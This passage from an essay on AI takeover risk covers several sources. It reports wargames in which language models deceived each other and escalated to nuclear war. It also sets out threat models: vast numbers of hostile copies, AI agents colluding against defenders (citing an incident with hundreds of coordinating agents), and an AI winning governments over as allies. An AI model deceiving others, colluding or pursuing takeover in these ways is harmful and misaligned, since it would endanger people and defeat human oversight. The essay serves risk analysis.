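The models deceived each other in sophisticated ways. Claude, for example, usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, then went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. The models' forecasts were often good, but they failed when they mattered most. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini correctly noted its habit of not following through. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack on that basis when the approaching deadline led GPT-5.2 to choose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

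This supports the case for limits, because a forecast based on past behaviour can fail when an opponent has reason to change. A single score for strategic skill can also mislead, since Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain some of the reversal. The models are now well behind the best. They played only each other, so nobody knows how they would have done against experienced diplomats.

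No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found more restraint in a smaller set of games. Two AI-run states with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again when one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the designers told one state to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game cause escalation more than the models' character does, though they ran each version only a few times and also let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. If they are right, we could better predict how a hostile AI would fight from its aims than from how today's models behave in an open-ended game.

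The first public test of people against a strong AI commander is only now due. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that the US Marine Corps planned to start one on 1 December 2026 and run it until April 2027. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors will play simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier groups. Their AI opponent comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, one of the two creators of the poker program Pluribus. A clear win for the machine would be notable, because *WGSR-Bench* (2025) judged language models to be at an early stage of strategic reasoning in wargames. It would still be a win in a simulator, which includes problems such as supply lorries breaking down only if somebody has programmed them in.

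### Winning through numbers and speed

AI systems might not need to be better strategists than people to defeat them. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed AI systems only about as capable as humans. Training one would take so much computing power that the same machines could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. If the copies shared a goal hostile to people, they could earn money, do research and win human supporters without any of them being a genius. The number of copies depends on a rough forecast of the computing power needed for training, and could be much too high or too low.

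Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have better strategies too, but several of the advantages they list don't depend on that. As Kraus summarises them, machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people, because the switches in computer chips work much faster than neurons. They could also remember far more and copy themselves within minutes. In their online notes to the chapter *We'd Lose*, Yudkowsky and Soares call trying to counter, contain or keep up with such machines "a dicey affair".

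Faster planning helps most when forces can act as quickly as they plan. At the rates in the Air Force's third trial, a human staff can complete about 75 rounds of planning a day, and the software more than 1,400. Most of those extra rounds could lead to action in a fight over computer networks. In a land campaign, though, revising a lorry column's orders more often doesn't make it travel faster, so most of the extra plans would only help prepare for the next decision.

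Copies of one model could also work together more easily than people do, because they can start with the same knowledge and possibly the same aims. Armies spend much of their effort passing information up and down the ranks and building trust between units. In August 2026, METR's investigation of a security incident found that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated with each other. But copies also share the same weaknesses, so a deception that works on one may work on all of them, much as the same trick kept beating superhuman Go programs.

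Barak and Edelman argue that defenders would have AI of their own. Kraus adds that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other highly capable AI agents, some of which would oppose a takeover. Cheap, fast models could also read through a more powerful AI's memories, messages and outputs for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if people can't reliably control what AI systems want, the defenders' agents might side with the attacker or make a deal that leaves humans out. Kraus thinks control may be easier than they expect and needn't be perfect to prevent collusion among so many agents.

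Much depends on whether the defenders' systems fail independently. If one agent in a hundred turns hostile, the loyal ones outnumber it 99 to 1. But if most of the world's agents are copies of a few models and a flaw in training turns one of those models hostile, a large share of the agents could change sides at once. Using systems that different developers have trained in different ways would reduce that risk, though the systems could still make a deal with each other.

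People also start with nearly all the physical resources, including the power stations, chip factories and weapons. An AI without an army would need robots, which take time to build, or people willing to act for it. Cortés found such people in the Tlaxcalans, who saw the Mexica as the greater enemy. A government could make a similar choice if an AI offered it a decisive advantage over a rival it distrusted. Humanity's advantage in resources therefore depends on whether the people who control them can agree to use them against the AI.
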